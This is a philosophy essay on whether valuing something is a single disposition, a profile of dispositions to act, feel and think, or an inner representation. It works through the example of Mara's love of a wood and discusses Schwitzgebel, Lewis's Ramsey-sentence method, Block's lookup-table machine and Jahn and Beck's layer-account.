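The woman's shame is a mask, but unlike the packing around a glass, it is inside the thing that has the disposition. Many philosophers have thought this impossible, arguing that an object is not disposed to give a response if something in the object would prevent it. But Ashwell argues in *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010) that anyone who accepts masks, and who thinks that typical dispositions are intrinsic to the things that have them, should accept internal masks too. Johansen's *Having a Disposition and Making a Contribution* also develops a theory of disposition ascriptions that allows for internal masks.

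If internal masks are possible, removing the mask should show whether the woman has the disposition. If she moves to a town without the taboo and at once joins the trust, we have good evidence that she had the disposition all along. But her upbringing may have shaped her so deeply that she would give nothing in any town. A defender can still say that she has a disposition to protect the wood, but we can no longer use that disposition to predict what she would do.

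Schwitzgebel can also point to what the woman feels and thinks in private, because his theory includes dispositions to have feelings and silent thoughts. She grieves for the fallen oaks and rehearses arguments against the road, which makes it easy to believe that she values the wood. But someone who identifies the value with a disposition to act can treat these facts only as symptoms of her valuing, not as part of it.

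### The argument from other mental states

Super-spartans are exceptional, but even in ordinary life Mara's behaviour depends on more than what she feels about the wood. Suppose that we try to define her value by a single conditional about behaviour:

> If someone asked Mara for money to protect the wood, she would give some.

A new fund asks her for money, and she refuses because she thinks it is fraudulent, though she values the wood as much as before. We can repair the conditional by adding "and she believed the fund was honest". The next spring, she needs her savings to pay for her father's care, so she gives nothing to anyone. We can add "and there was nothing else that she wanted more", but this condition, like the first, refers to another of her mental states.

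Choosing a different piece of behaviour doesn't help. Mara values the wood, but she fells three of its oaks herself when she thinks they carry a disease that will spread to the rest. With suitable beliefs and other wants, someone who values the wood might do almost anything to it. Giving isn't enough to show that someone values it either, since a landowner with no interest in trees would also give if he wanted the tax relief.

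The argument goes back to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach, who both published versions of it in 1957. Place (1999) counts Geach among Ryle's critics. In *Perceiving*, Chisholm raises the problem for a definition of meaning proposed by Carnap. Roughly, a word's meaning for a speaker is the condition a thing must satisfy for the speaker to be willing to apply the word to it. Karl, a German speaker, mistakes a fox for a dog and is willing to call it "Hund", so by the definition the fox satisfies the condition for "Hund".

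We might say instead that things must satisfy the condition *more often than not* for Karl to apply the word. But if Karl has never met another fox, this fox fails the condition for "Fuchs", his word for a fox. The obvious remedy is to say that Karl must *believe* the thing satisfies the condition. That gives the right answer, but it makes the definition useless to anyone who hoped to explain belief in terms of what people are willing to say.

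Schlosser explains in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable* why masks do not remove the difficulty. If we say only that Mara is *disposed* to give when someone asks, and not what she would do in any particular case, her refusal to give to the fraudulent fund is no counterexample. But part of valuing the wood is withholding money from people one thinks will steal it, so her belief about the fund doesn't merely get in the way of her love of the wood, as packing gets in the way of a blow. Schlosser argues that a mental state's connections with other mental states are essential to it, so a definition that leaves them out is wrong even if it has no exceptions.

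Stalnaker's formula already mentions beliefs, so it can treat Mara's gift to the trust, her refusal of the fund and her felling of the sick oaks as manifestations of one disposition. But because it mentions beliefs, it can't define values or explain the mind in purely behavioural terms. Stalnaker defines belief by a matching formula that mentions desires, so each definition depends on the other. A philosopher who only wants to know what distinguishes valuing from other mental states can accept this.

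Functionalists have a standard way to remove the circle, which they owe to Lewis. They replace the names of mental states with variables and define all the states together. Applied to Mara, with most of the detail missing, the result is:

> There are inner states *v*, *b* and *f* such that *v* and *b* together tend to cause giving to the trust, *f* tends to prevent that giving, and Mara is in *v*.

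Here *v* is meant to be her valuing the wood, *b* her belief that the trust protects it, and *f* her concern for her father. The definition contains no mental words, so it isn't circular. Schlosser argues that behaviourists can use the same method if the variables stand for the causal bases of dispositions to behave. These bases can interfere with one another, as when too much coffee stops a tired person from falling asleep. Schlosser still rejects behaviourism for other reasons, including its inability to explain inner speech.

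The method does little to support the view that a value is one disposition, because the definition as it stands fits too many states. A desire for tax relief could also combine with a belief about the trust to cause giving. To single out Mara's value, we would have to add that *v* combines with a belief about disease to cause felling, with a belief about fraud to cause refusal, and so on. We would then be describing *v* by its place in a large network of causes and effects, as a causal-role functionalist would.

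### Dispositions that conflict

Stalnaker's formula allows for Mara's beliefs but does not cover cases where she wants two incompatible things. When she votes for the road so that an ambulance can reach her father sooner, she knowingly acts against the wood. According to *Conflicts of Desire*, a later essay by Ashwell, functionalists usually assume that a person's mental states fix the person's dispositions to behave only when taken together, and that these dispositions don't conflict even when the states do. On this assumption, Mara's love of the wood and her concern for her father jointly dispose her to vote for the road, and she has no disposition to vote against it.

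If only Mara's whole mind has dispositions to behave, then none of them belongs to her love of the wood in particular, and the one-disposition account has no disposition to identify that love with.

Ashwell (2009), in *Desires and Dispositions*, rejects the assumption that a single object cannot have conflicting dispositions. Her argument does not depend on anything about minds, but she applies it to desire. Someone who loves the taste of coffee but needs to sleep is disposed both to drink it and to refrain. She suggests that philosophers have overlooked this because they modelled mental states on beliefs, which people usually keep consistent.

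On Ashwell's view, Mara is disposed both to vote against the road and to vote for it. Each of her values can then have its own disposition, as the one-disposition account needs. But the two dispositions can't both be plain conditionals, since she would cast only one of the votes. Ashwell accepts this and treats dispositions as fundamental properties from which a mind is built. A philosopher who was drawn to dispositions because they seemed to be only facts about what people would do has to give up that view of them.

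### One disposition with many manifestations

Conflicting dispositions don't help with the radio man, who has only the disposition to act. The natural reply is that valuing involves a richer disposition, which shows itself in feelings and thoughts as well as actions. Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) is the best-known source for dispositions of this kind. A hard object resists pressure, makes a sharp sound when struck, and hurts people who bump into it. Ryle thought that most of the dispositions that interest us in people also show themselves in many different ways. He remarks that Jane Austen had to describe how the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* acted, spoke, thought and felt in many situations to show her particular kind of pride.

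In these terms, Mara has one disposition that shows in her cheques, her walks, her misery after the storm and the way she reads a planning map. The radio man has only part of such a disposition. The woman in the censorious town has all of it, but her shame masks its outward manifestations. Smithies and Weiss mention that desire could similarly be a complex disposition both to feel and to act, although they prefer their own theory.

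This fits the cases well, but it is hard to say why it counts as *one* disposition. We can't count dispositions by the kinds of response they produce, because a fragile cup that might crack or shatter would then have two fragilities. Having a single word for something doesn't guarantee that it is a single disposition either, because we could invent a word for being both soluble and magnetic.

A better proposal is that responses belong to one disposition if they share a causal basis, as the effects of hardness all come from how firmly an object's particles hold together. We can't tell by reflection whether Mara's giving and her grief share a basis, so on this proposal science would have to determine how many dispositions she has. Owens (2014) would reject the proposal. Owens reads Ryle as holding that a mental state consists in being disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways, and argues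 that ascribing a disposition does not pick out a particular internal state. On that reading, a common cause in Mara's brain would not make her giving and her grief part of one disposition.

The remaining option is to find a rule that unites the responses. Stalnaker's formula does this for actions, but it leaves out Mara's misery after the storm, which is not a way of helping the wood. We could widen the rule to "responds as someone who values the wood would respond", but we could only explain how such a person responds by listing what they would do, feel and think in various situations, which is what a profile theorist offers. So defenders of the one-disposition account can either keep the rule for actions and count the radio man as valuing radios, or exclude him by including feelings and thoughts, which turns their account into a profile account.

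A defender might try to avoid this choice by ranking the manifestations. *A puzzle about desire* observes in a note that for most action-based theorists, action is the essential manifestation of a desire, while pleasure at the thought of getting what one wants is not. Mara's value could then be a disposition to act that usually, but not necessarily, brings feelings with it. This is a real alternative to a profile. But if the feelings are inessential, the radio man lacks nothing essential, and the first counterexample still applies.

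### When the count matters

If two philosophers agree about everything Mara would do, feel and think, but one calls this a single disposition and the other calls it forty, they may disagree only about the word "disposition". The dispute is substantive when the two counts lead to different conclusions or expectations about someone.

The man who sends the trust money every spring but feels nothing when the oaks come down is a case of the first sort. He values the wood fully if feelings are inessential to valuing. If they are part of valuing, he falls short of Mara, and there may be no definite answer to whether he still counts as valuing the wood. Calling Mara's many responses "one disposition" does not settle which view is right, because we would still have to say whether someone can have the disposition with half of its manifestations permanently missing.

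Judgements of how *much* someone values a thing can also differ from the strength of a single response. The encyclopedia gives the example of a parent who wants a child to do well and is more strongly disposed to help when wide awake than when sleepy, and in a good mood than in a bad one. The child's welfare does not seem to matter less to the parent at bedtime. The thought of a dog biting the child may also horrify the parent far more than the thought of chickenpox, even if the parent judges the two to be about equally bad for the child. A theory that equates the strength of a desire with the strength of one response has to treat these fluctuations as changes in the desire or find a mask for each of them. If the theory relies on many responses instead, one of them can vary while the desire stays equally strong.

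There could also be evidence about whether the responses have a common source. If one inner state produces Mara's giving, her grief and her attention to the planning map, then whatever weakens that state should tend to weaken all three. If they have separate sources, she might stop giving and grieve as much as ever. Carolyn Morillo and Timothy Schroeder both think that desire in general has a common source, the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system. Morillo identifies its activity with pleasure, while Schroeder holds that pleasure is one of its effects. The encyclopedia also reports that rats without a working reward system still seem to enjoy the taste of food, which suggests that at least some enjoyment does not depend on that system. But a rat enjoying food is too different from a woman loving a wood for this to tell us whether Mara's responses would weaken separately. Even if they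 had a single source, that would not show that her value is a disposition to act, because the source would explain her grief as directly as her giving and would be no more a disposition to give than to grieve.

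## Valuing as a whole functional profile

If Mara's grief is as much a part of her valuing the wood as her giving is, defenders of a profile account have to explain what else valuing includes and how much of the profile a person can lack and still value something for its own sake.

### What belongs in the profile

Samuel Scheffler gives the best-known list, which Kubala sets out in order to criticise. On Scheffler's view, people who value something noninstrumentally believe that it is good or worthy, are prone to a range of emotions about it, experience those emotions as appropriate, and treat certain facts about it as reasons when deciding what to do. An opera lover, for example, is ecstatic at the end of *Götterdämmerung* and disappointed when bad weather cancels a performance. Because the emotions must seem appropriate to the person who has them, a listener who weeps at the end of the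 third act and is embarrassed about it does not qualify.

Other philosophers put more weight on the emotions. Niko Kolodny, who treats love as a way of valuing a relationship, emphasises emotional vulnerability, such as a tendency to be glad when things go well for the beloved and distressed when they go badly. R. Jay Wallace also connects valuing with emotional vulnerability, and considers how valuing something affects people's view of the past. People who are attached to something tend to be glad that it exists, so they find it hard to regret whatever its existence depended on. If Mara learned that the wood survived only because plague had killed the villagers who were about to fell it, she might be unable to wish wholeheartedly that history had gone differently.

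In *Valuing Anger*, Kauppinen (2017) uses "caring" for a bundle of emotions, the desires that go with them and a tendency to notice events that affect the thing cared about. His list of emotions, taken from Agnieszka Jaworska, includes joy when the thing flourishes, fear when it is in danger and relief when it escapes. He also cites Elizabeth Anderson's point that the emotions vary with the object. A friend's success can make someone proud, but the beauty of mathematics calls for other feelings. Pleasures show even more clearly that no single list of emotions fits everything people value. As *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ* points out, people can value a pleasure for its own sake without being proud of it or grieving when it stops.

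These philosophers would all agree that Mara values the wood, but they disagree about people who are less like her. Scheffler requires a belief that the thing is good. Kubala does not. Besides Rafael and his football, he describes a viewer who looks forward to a trashy television show and would be upset if the network cancelled it, but can't name anything valuable about it. Kauppinen thinks people must both care about a thing and regard their caring as warranted, because they sometimes care more about a thing than they think it merits. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, goes further and requires that people be disposed to take the attitude as representative of who they are and who they want to be. Ivan's sister, who doesn't care whether she keeps her desire to want a promotion, meets Frankfurt's condition but probably fails Raibley's.

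Kauppinen adds anger to the list, at least for some objects. He thinks the Great Barrier Reef gives everyone a reason to care about it, though they are free not to, since nobody can care about everything valuable. But the reason not to destroy it applies to people whether they care or not. Someone who values the reef in this way expects others to respect that reason and is disposed to be angry, not merely sad, when they don't. This seems right for reefs and old woods, but someone can value an afternoon nap for its own sake without holding anyone to account over it.

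For Mara, a short version of the profile might contain these eight conditionals:

1. *Action.* If the trust asked her for money and she thought it honest, she would give some.
2. *Emotion.* If a storm brought down more of the oaks, she would be sad.
3. *Her view of the emotion.* If a friend laughed at her for being sad about trees, her sadness would still seem fitting to her.
4. *Attention.* If the local paper mentioned the wood, the item would catch her eye.
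5. *Deliberation.* If the council asked her to choose between two routes for a road, she would count damage to the wood as a reason against a route.
6. *Effects on other states.* If she came to believe that firewood was spreading an oak disease, she would start to want a ban on moving it.
7. *Judgement.* If someone asked whether the wood was worth protecting, she would say yes and mean it.
8. *Its own sake.* If a new flood barrier did everything useful that the wood does for the town, she would still want the wood to stay.

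### Schwitzgebel's version

Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, builds a general theory on lists of this kind. He claims that to have an attitude is mainly to have dispositions that match the stereotype for that attitude well enough and in the right respects. The stereotype is the cluster of properties that people would regard as characteristic of someone with the attitude, even if they had never thought about it before. For example, most of us can say straight away that a nerdish love of squids includes pride in knowing a lot of squid biology and strong feelings about how squids compare with octopuses, though perhaps nobody has ever asked us.

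One of his examples is valuing a marriage. People who value their marriage work through its tensions without resenting the time it takes, don't seriously consider an affair, and would be alarmed if their spouse's attitude seemed to change. They are also disposed to say that they value it, but this is a small part of the stereotype. When someone accuses a spouse of not valuing the marriage enough, the complaint is usually about the other dispositions.

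In *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024), a post on his blog The Splintered Mind, Schwitzgebel sorts the dispositions into three classes: behavioural (tendencies to act), phenomenal (tendencies to have conscious experiences) and cognitive (tendencies to enter other mental states). A father who wants his daughter to do well at school encourages her, feels anxious when she neglects her work, and rejects any desire of his own that conflicts with her doing well. Schwitzgebel calls his view "liberal" dispositionalism because feelings and thoughts count as much as behaviour. He holds that once a person's dispositions are fully described, there is no further fact about what the person desires or values. The brain's stored representation of the thing, if there is one, matters only because of the dispositions it supports.

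Schwitzgebel allows people to fall short of a stereotype in two ways. Circumstances may excuse the failure, as when the father stops encouraging homework because the house is on fire. Or the person may lack part of the profile, like an extravert who doesn't enjoy parties. In the second case, the person still qualifies if the rest of the match is close enough.

It isn't always obvious which kind of failure has occurred. A man on a diet reaches for the chocolate cake, tells himself he shouldn't, looks away, and perhaps eats it in the end. Ashwell, who thinks a person can have conflicting dispositions, could say that he has two desires, each with its own disposition. On that description, he still has the desire to refrain, and the cake merely keeps it from showing. Schwitzgebel prefers to compare him to someone who is extraverted in some ways and introverted in others. He has part of the profile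 for wanting the cake and part of the profile for wanting to leave it alone, and if he eats it, most of what remains is the second part.

### How much is enough?

To decide whether a match is close enough, we need to know how much each part of the profile counts and how good the overall match has to be. Schwitzgebel gives no numbers for either, but some invented ones show how much depends on them. Suppose that a person scores 1 for each of Mara's eight conditionals that is true of them and 0 for each that is false. We multiply each score *m* by a weight *w*, where the weights add up to 1, and count the person as valuing the wood if the total reaches some threshold:

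> fit = *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … + *w*₈*m*₈

The man who sends the trust money every spring satisfies five of the eight conditionals: those about giving, the road, the firewood, the judgement and the flood barrier. But he would not be sad about the oaks, so he has no sadness to regard as fitting, and he would skip the item in the paper. A poet could satisfy a different five. She mourns every fallen tree, thinks her grief fitting, reads everything about the wood, and thinks it worth protecting whatever the flood barrier does. But she would never give money, would ignore the wood when choosing a route for the road, and would form no new wants on hearing about the disease.

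| Weights | Donor's fit | Poet's fit |
|---|---|---|
| All eight equal (1/8 each) | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Action and deliberation 1/4 each, the others 1/12 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Emotion and her view of it 1/4 each, the others 1/12 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

The donor and the poet stay the same in every row, and only the weights and the threshold change. With equal weights, both value the wood if the threshold is 0.6, and neither does if it is 0.7. With unequal weights, only one of them values it at either threshold, and which one depends on whether action or emotion counts for more.

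Schwitzgebel accepts that the emphasis can vary with the describer's interests. The trust's treasurer may care most about who will pay for fences, and the poet's biographer about what moved her. But Mara scores 1 whatever the weights. Her cousin, whom the trust's letter would win over at once, satisfies the conditional about giving and probably none of the others, so he scores 0.25 at most. The profile therefore handles finks better than a single conditional does, because the letter would make one conditional true of him but leave the others false.

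Adding up scores also ignores how the parts of the profile are connected. In *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur*, Zhang describes Peta, who judges ice cream sandwiches to be delicious but wants to eat one only because her friends have bet that she will. Otherwise she would hardly ever buy one. Peter makes the same judgement, and he wants the sandwiches because of what he thinks is good about them. Peta's judgement and desire merely occur together, so Zhang doubts that she values the sandwiches at all. Similarly, a man might give to the trust to impress a colleague and also happen to be sad whenever any tree falls.

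We can deal with such people by adding conditionals about how the parts of the profile are connected. Mara loves the oaks for their age. If she learned someone had planted them in 1990, she would give less readily and grieve less when one fell. Bennett Helm, whom Kauppinen cites, describes another kind of connection. If you are happy when something does well because you care about it, you are committed to being sad if it does badly. These connections make the profile more than a set of separate tendencies, but they also make it unlikely that any set of fixed weights could capture it.

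### Splintered cases

Some people fit neither a profile nor its opposite. Schwitzgebel imagines Alfred, a regional manager who owes his position partly to undeserved favours from an older colleague, Bertie. Alfred sincerely tells his spouse that he is grateful, and before meeting Bertie he can sometimes work himself up to feeling it. At other times he is embarrassed by the connection and thinks he would have risen anyway. He would react gratefully if Bertie appeared now looking rumpled and insecure, but not if Bertie looked sleek and confident. Schwitzgebel says that Alfred is kind of grateful, and that once we have described his dispositions we have nothing more to find out.

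The dispositions involved in valuing can conflict in the same way. A woman might plan her whole week around her old father's visits and be irritable from the moment he arrives. She sincerely says that she values him, and she would be comforted to hear that this is enough to make it true. Schwitzgebel distrusts theories that offer this comfort. He thinks we should keep words like "value" for the broad patterns in how people live, which often differ from what they tell themselves.

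A sincere feeling may even come with almost none of the pattern of dispositions, in which case Schwitzgebel calls it a wraith of the attitude. For a minute, a visitor to the wood may think that nothing in the world matters more than these trees, and feel certain of it, yet be no more inclined than before to do, feel or notice anything because of them. On a profile account, the visitor doesn't value the wood, even for that minute. If all the dispositions were present for that minute, Schwitzgebel could say that the visitor briefly valued it, though "value" suggests something longer-lasting.

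Profiles can also overlap. Schwitzgebel once had a nineteen-year-old neighbour, whom he calls Ethan, with an expensive new pickup truck. Ethan told him he had to go to a community college because he couldn't afford a four-year school. Suppose he generally lives this way. Then he wants such a truck more than a four-year education, values it more, and believes it is more important. Nearly the same dispositions make all three descriptions true, although philosophers usually treat desires and beliefs as very different kinds of state. The profiles differ mainly in what is central to them. "Wanting" suggests a more visceral pull, and "believing" has more to do with what he would say and conclude.

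Ethan is a convenient example because his dispositions all agree. A reader commenting on *Desiring, Valuing, and Believing Good* (2012), Schwitzgebel's earlier post about Ethan, says he would rather someone saved his own daughter from drowning than two children he didn't know, though he believes it would be better to save the two. Kauppinen likewise values his children more than other people's without thinking them more valuable. Schwitzgebel replies to the reader that "better" also has a less impartial sense, for which the objection has less force. That may be true, but the impartial belief is still a belief, and millions of parents hold it. So the profiles for valuing something and for believing it valuable overlap less than Ethan's case suggests. The theory can accommodate this because it allows profiles to diverge.

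If profiles overlap, it makes little sense to count a person's values. Mara values the wood. Does she also value its oaks, its three oldest oaks, and the last old wood in the county, which is the same wood? In the 2024 post, Schwitzgebel jokes that a person has exactly 4,628,414 desires, then says that the question of how many has no answer. He compares describing someone's attitudes to describing the shape of a complicated figure, where many descriptions can be roughly right without the figure having a separate part for each.

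Some differences between valued objects can still be real. Kubala considers whether Rafael values football or only the buzz of the tournament, and suggests watching what he does after the tournament. If he keeps following matches, he probably valued football. Mara loves both the wood and its oaks, but there is no such test for whether she has one value or two unless someone proposes replacing the oaks with beeches.

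### Defining all the states at once

The description of Mara's profile refers to her beliefs and wants, and the descriptions of their profiles refer to what she values. Schwitzgebel can accept this circularity because he is happy to describe attitudes in everyday psychological language. Causal-role functionalists usually want to remove it by using Lewis's method of defining all the states together.

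In a 1972 paper, Lewis introduced the method with a detective story. The detective tells the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. X was once Body's business partner, Y set a bomb in the attic, and X handed Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. The guests don't know who these people are, but they understand the story. "X" means whoever did the things the story says X did, so if Plum did them, X is Plum. The story can describe X and Z partly by their dealings with each other because it introduces them together.

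Lewis treats everyday psychology as a story of this kind, with mental states as the unknown conspirators. The method begins by collecting the things that everyone knows about how these states work. A very small theory might be:

Seeing a felling notice tends to cause the belief that the wood is in danger. Valuing the wood and believing that it is in danger together tend to cause both alarm and a letter to the council. Alarm tends to cause sleeplessness.

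Next, we replace each mental term with a variable. Valuing the wood becomes *x*, the belief becomes *y*, and alarm becomes *z*. Notices, letters and sleeplessness are things that we can identify without psychology, so they keep their names, here N, L and S. If an arrow stands for "tends to cause" and a plus sign for "together with", we can now assert that there are states which do what the theory describes:

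> ∃*x* ∃*y* ∃*z* [(N → *y*) & (*x* + *y* → *z*) & (*x* + *y* → L) & (*z* → S)]

Philosophers call this the theory's Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey. The symbol ∃ means "there is". Valuing the wood is then being in the state that occupies the first of the three roles:

> Mara values the wood if and only if ∃*x* ∃*y* ∃*z* [(N → *y*) & (*x* + *y* → *z*) & (*x* + *y* → L) & (*z* → S) & Mara is in *x*].

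We define the belief by changing only the last clause, to "Mara is in *y*", and alarm by changing it to "Mara is in *z*". No mental term appears on the right-hand side of any of these definitions, so none of them depends on another. Simultaneous equations work in a similar way. Neither *x* + *y* = 10 nor *x* − *y* = 4 alone determines *x* or *y*, but together they give *x* = 7 and *y* = 3.

Four clauses are far too few, because the neighbour's concern for the price of his house would also fit the role of *x*. An adequate version would include everything in her profile and the corresponding truths about belief, fear and other mental states.

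Some of what everyone knows about the mind may be false, in which case perhaps no states would fit the whole theory. Lewis therefore suggested that it might be enough for *most* of the clauses to be true. Suppose the theory has eight clauses and six are enough. There are 28 ways to choose the six, and the weakened theory is true if every clause in at least one of these sets is true. This is Lewis's counterpart to matching "closely enough", here with equal weight for each clause and a threshold of three quarters.

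Functionalists disagree about whether a value is the state that fills the role or the property of having some state that fills it. If a state of Mara's brain fills the role, Lewis says that her valuing the wood is that brain state, while others say that it is the property. Paterson (2018), in *Doxastic Dispositions*, rejects both kinds of functionalism about belief in favour of a purely dispositional view. He also argues that we should not identify even one particular object's disposition with its causal basis, because the same disposition can have more than one such basis. If Mara's brain slowly changed over thirty years, while everything she would do, feel and think about the wood stayed the same, it would be odd to say that one value had ended and another begun.

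### Same responses, different insides

Mara's profile could belong to a creature whose inner workings are nothing like hers. In 1981 Ned Block described a hypothetical machine that illustrates this. Its programmers write and store every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine searches for a stored conversation that begins exactly as the current one has, and prints the next line. It could pass for a person, but Block concluded that it has no intelligence of its own, because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand.

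Nobody could build Block's machine, but he needed it only to be possible in principle. If the person typing can choose among a thousand sentences at each turn, by the thirtieth turn there are 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, possible sequences of remarks to prepare for. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Suppose that the programmers wrote every reply as Mara would have written it. The machine argues against the road, asks about the saplings and rejects any bargain that would mean losing an oak. In Mara, one state helps produce all of these responses by combining with different beliefs, whereas each of the machine's replies comes from its own entry in the table. We could delete every line about saplings without changing the lines about the road. Nothing in the machine plays the causal role of *x*, so a causal-role functionalist will say that it values nothing, even though its replies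 match Mara's.

Someone who defined valuing by verbal behaviour alone would have to say that the machine values the wood. Schwitzgebel can deny this because his profile also includes dispositions to feel, and we have no reason to think that a table of sentences would feel sad about anything. To separate his view from causal-role functionalism, we need a creature that has the feelings as well as the verbal behaviour.

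Schwitzgebel's example is a visit from the planet Beta Hydri. The BetaHydrians will give two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum. They think such trades wise, and they daydream about the praise they will get when they return home loaded with molybdenum. They are conscious, and when a trade succeeds they feel a swelling in their shoulders, which they translate as "the pleasure of success". People on Earth would naturally say that the BetaHydrians value molybdenum over gold, without knowing anything about their biology. Schwitzgebel then supposes that they are balsa wood all the way through, with no internal structure, but that their dispositions are still stable and not accidental. He says that they still value molybdenum. A causal-role functionalist must disagree, because uniform balsa wood has no distinct inner states that could combine and cause anything.

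It is hard to know how much to trust anyone's judgement about this case. Many people will doubt that balsa wood could feel pleasure or have such complicated dispositions with nothing to support them, and for them the case is not a test. But if we grant the possibility, Schwitzgebel's answer is more attractive. Block's machine seems fraudulent because its programmers made all its choices in advance, whereas nobody made the BetaHydrians' choices for them. Finding the balsa wood would not give us reason to think they had never cared about molybdenum.

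The two versions can also disagree in the opposite direction. Lewis described a madman whose pain has none of the usual causes and effects. The madman counts as being in pain because he is in the state that plays the role of pain in most people. Suppose a man is in the state that plays the role of valuing the wood in everyone else, but in him the state has no effect. He never thinks about the wood and would happily see it become a car park. If we treat valuing as Lewis treats pain, this man values the wood.

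Schwitzgebel rejects this, and he seems right to. With pain, one can at least suppose that the madman has the characteristic feeling, whereas the man in the example has no feeling, thought or inclination in favour of the wood. A functionalist can avoid the result by requiring that the state play its role in the person who has it, but will then agree with Schwitzgebel about nearly every actual person, since some organised set of inner states presumably supports real people's dispositions. Schwitzgebel also says he would consider identifying each person's attitude with whatever underlies the relevant dispositions in that person, if that were the way to let attitudes cause actions.

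### Whose list is it?

A critic may object that the list is arbitrary. Mara's eight conditionals were easy to write, but someone else would have written a different eight, and Scheffler, Kauppinen and Raibley don't agree on what must be there. Schwitzgebel's stereotypes strengthen the objection, since they depend on what some group would regard as characteristic. For most purposes he chooses well-educated English speakers, who could be wrong. He admits that a property can belong to the stereotype of fashion models even if most models don't have it.

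The reply is that other people's opinions determine only what the word "values" applies to. If English speakers came to think that valuing a place required anger at those who harm it, some gentle people would no longer count as valuing the places they love, but their feelings would not have changed. Any word depends on its users in this way. Schwitzgebel also thinks we should choose among possible lists by asking what we care about when we describe people. We ask what others value because we want to know how they will treat it, what will hurt them and whether we can rely on them. A list that left out either feeling or action would be a poor guide to these things.

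This is a good reply to the complaint that anything could go on the list, but it works less well when the dispute is about a particular item. Scheffler and Kubala disagree about whether Rafael must believe that football is worthwhile in order to value it, and we can predict his behaviour and moods equally well whoever is right. A profile theorist can say that the belief is one item among many, so Rafael values football without it but is an imperfect example. Scheffler would not accept that compromise, because he thinks the belief is a necessary condition.

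Another objection, from Timothy Schroeder, is that "messy" theories of this sort neglect what science can tell us about why the items go together, and some critics add that a profile therefore explains nothing. In 2012 Schwitzgebel replied that no brain-imaging study had produced categories that better serve our purposes in ascribing attitudes. He accepts that research can change the stereotypes, as studies of sexism have already changed what people expect of a sexist. He also points out that people change to fit stereotypes. Someone who thinks of herself as a nature lover may start noticing birds because that is what nature lovers do, and then the items go together partly because we expect them to.

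### Creatures unlike us

Unlike Mara, a dog can't read the paper, answer questions or have views about whether its sadness is silly. If valuing requires a good match with a human profile, it seems that a dog could hardly value anything, and neither could an alien whose emotions had no names in English.

For aliens, Schwitzgebel can describe the profile more abstractly. A BetaHydrian's shoulders swell when it gets what it has been striving for, and its other responses fit with that, even though the swelling is not a human feeling. For animals, he suggests that we tacitly leave out parts of the stereotype. When we say that a dog believes there is a bone by the tree, nobody takes us to mean that the dog would say so if asked. We can also make stereotypes specifically for animals, such as "territorial".

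If we drop language from the profile, then reflection, then feeling, only a tendency to act is left, and the man who turns on radios would satisfy it. A reasonable limit is to leave out only what a creature lacks for reasons unrelated to the attitude. A dog doesn't say that it values its owner because it can't talk, so its silence is no evidence of how much the owner matters to it. If it was equally content with anyone who fed it and never looked up when its owner came home, that would be strong evidence that it didn't value its owner. Raibley's requirement that people identify with what they value is harder to place. Perhaps dogs fail to meet it only because they don't reflect, in which case we can leave it out. Or perhaps identifying with an attitude is what distinguishes valuing from wanting, in which case dogs want things but don't value them.

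### Borderline cases

"Closely enough" is vague, and no experiment could show that the threshold is 0.6 rather than 0.7. The donor and the poet may be borderline. Some people will think that what a person values is too important to have borderline cases. "Kind of" is a frustrating answer for a court that must decide whether a dead man valued the land he left to his children, or for a woman who wants to know whether her husband values their marriage.

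But we manage with vague words for many important things. A child, for example, does not become an adult in a particular second. *How to Dissolve the Moral Problem* treats even "believe" as vague, within a dispositional theory of belief, to tackle Smith's puzzle about how moral judgements can be both objective and practical. Vague words also have clear cases. By any sensible threshold, Mara values the wood and her cousin does not.

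Alfred's case differs from that of someone who is borderline tall. Two people who are borderline tall must be about the same height, but the donor and the poet get the same score under equal weights even though their lives are almost opposite. So calling them "borderline" leaves out most of what anyone would want to know about them. The woman who asks about her husband is better off hearing that he would give up his job for the marriage but has stopped listening to her at dinner. If she accepts all this and still asks whether he really values the marriage, she must think there is some further fact to find.

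## The view that a value is a representation beneath the dispositions

On the representational account there is such a fact, namely whether the husband has an inner state that represents the marriage as valuable. Jahn and Beck call this view the layer-account, because it places valuing in a layer beneath a person's dispositions. They contrast it with the surface-account, which is the profile account in its purely dispositional form. In slightly different words, their definitions are:

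On the *surface-account*, to value something is to have enough of the dispositions characteristic of valuing it, and to have them strongly enough. On the *layer-account*, it is to be in a mental state that represents that thing as valuable.

A layer theorist agrees that Mara is disposed to give to the trust and to grieve for the oaks. On this view, her inner state normally causes these responses, so they are evidence that she is in it, much as a fever is evidence of an infection. But her valuing consists in the state itself, not in the responses.

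The definition leaves open whether the state is more like a belief or a desire. Smith's view that valuing is a kind of believing fits the first option. Lewis's appeal to second-order desires fits the second, and so does Gilbert Harman's view that valuing is a particular kind of desiring, though Harman admitted he couldn't say which kind. Jahn and Beck point out that such philosophers rarely say whether the belief or desire is a representation or a pattern of dispositions, so one could turn most of their theories into surface-accounts.

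The layer-account requires representations to be real inner states, so it conflicts with interpretationism, the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that best explain its behaviour as a whole. An interpreter could attribute a value to Mara without supposing that any particular state inside her corresponds to it.

Jahn and Beck argue that the two accounts differ even if a representation is defined by what it does, as many functionalists define it. A representation plays its role inside the mind, while the dispositions in the surface-account belong to Mara as a whole. For example, a stored representation of the wood might supply a premise for Mara's planning, many steps away from anything she does or feels.

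### Barak's depression

Jahn and Beck compare the accounts by imagining Barak, who at first is an excellent partner to Abby. He works hard to resolve their quarrels, shares her joys and worries, and takes her needs seriously when he makes decisions. Both accounts imply that he values the partnership. On the surface-account, valuing it consists in having these dispositions, while on the layer-account they are only evidence that he values it.

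Then work wears Barak down, he loses touch with his closest friends, and his health gets worse. He starts to forget what Abby needs and is less affected by what happens to her. When they talk about it, he says he still values the partnership, and he is still willing to make some effort. On the surface-account, it is now unclear whether he values it, and surface theorists may disagree about where the threshold lies or whether valuing comes in degrees. On the layer-account, he most likely does, since his words and his remaining dispositions are both evidence of the underlying state.

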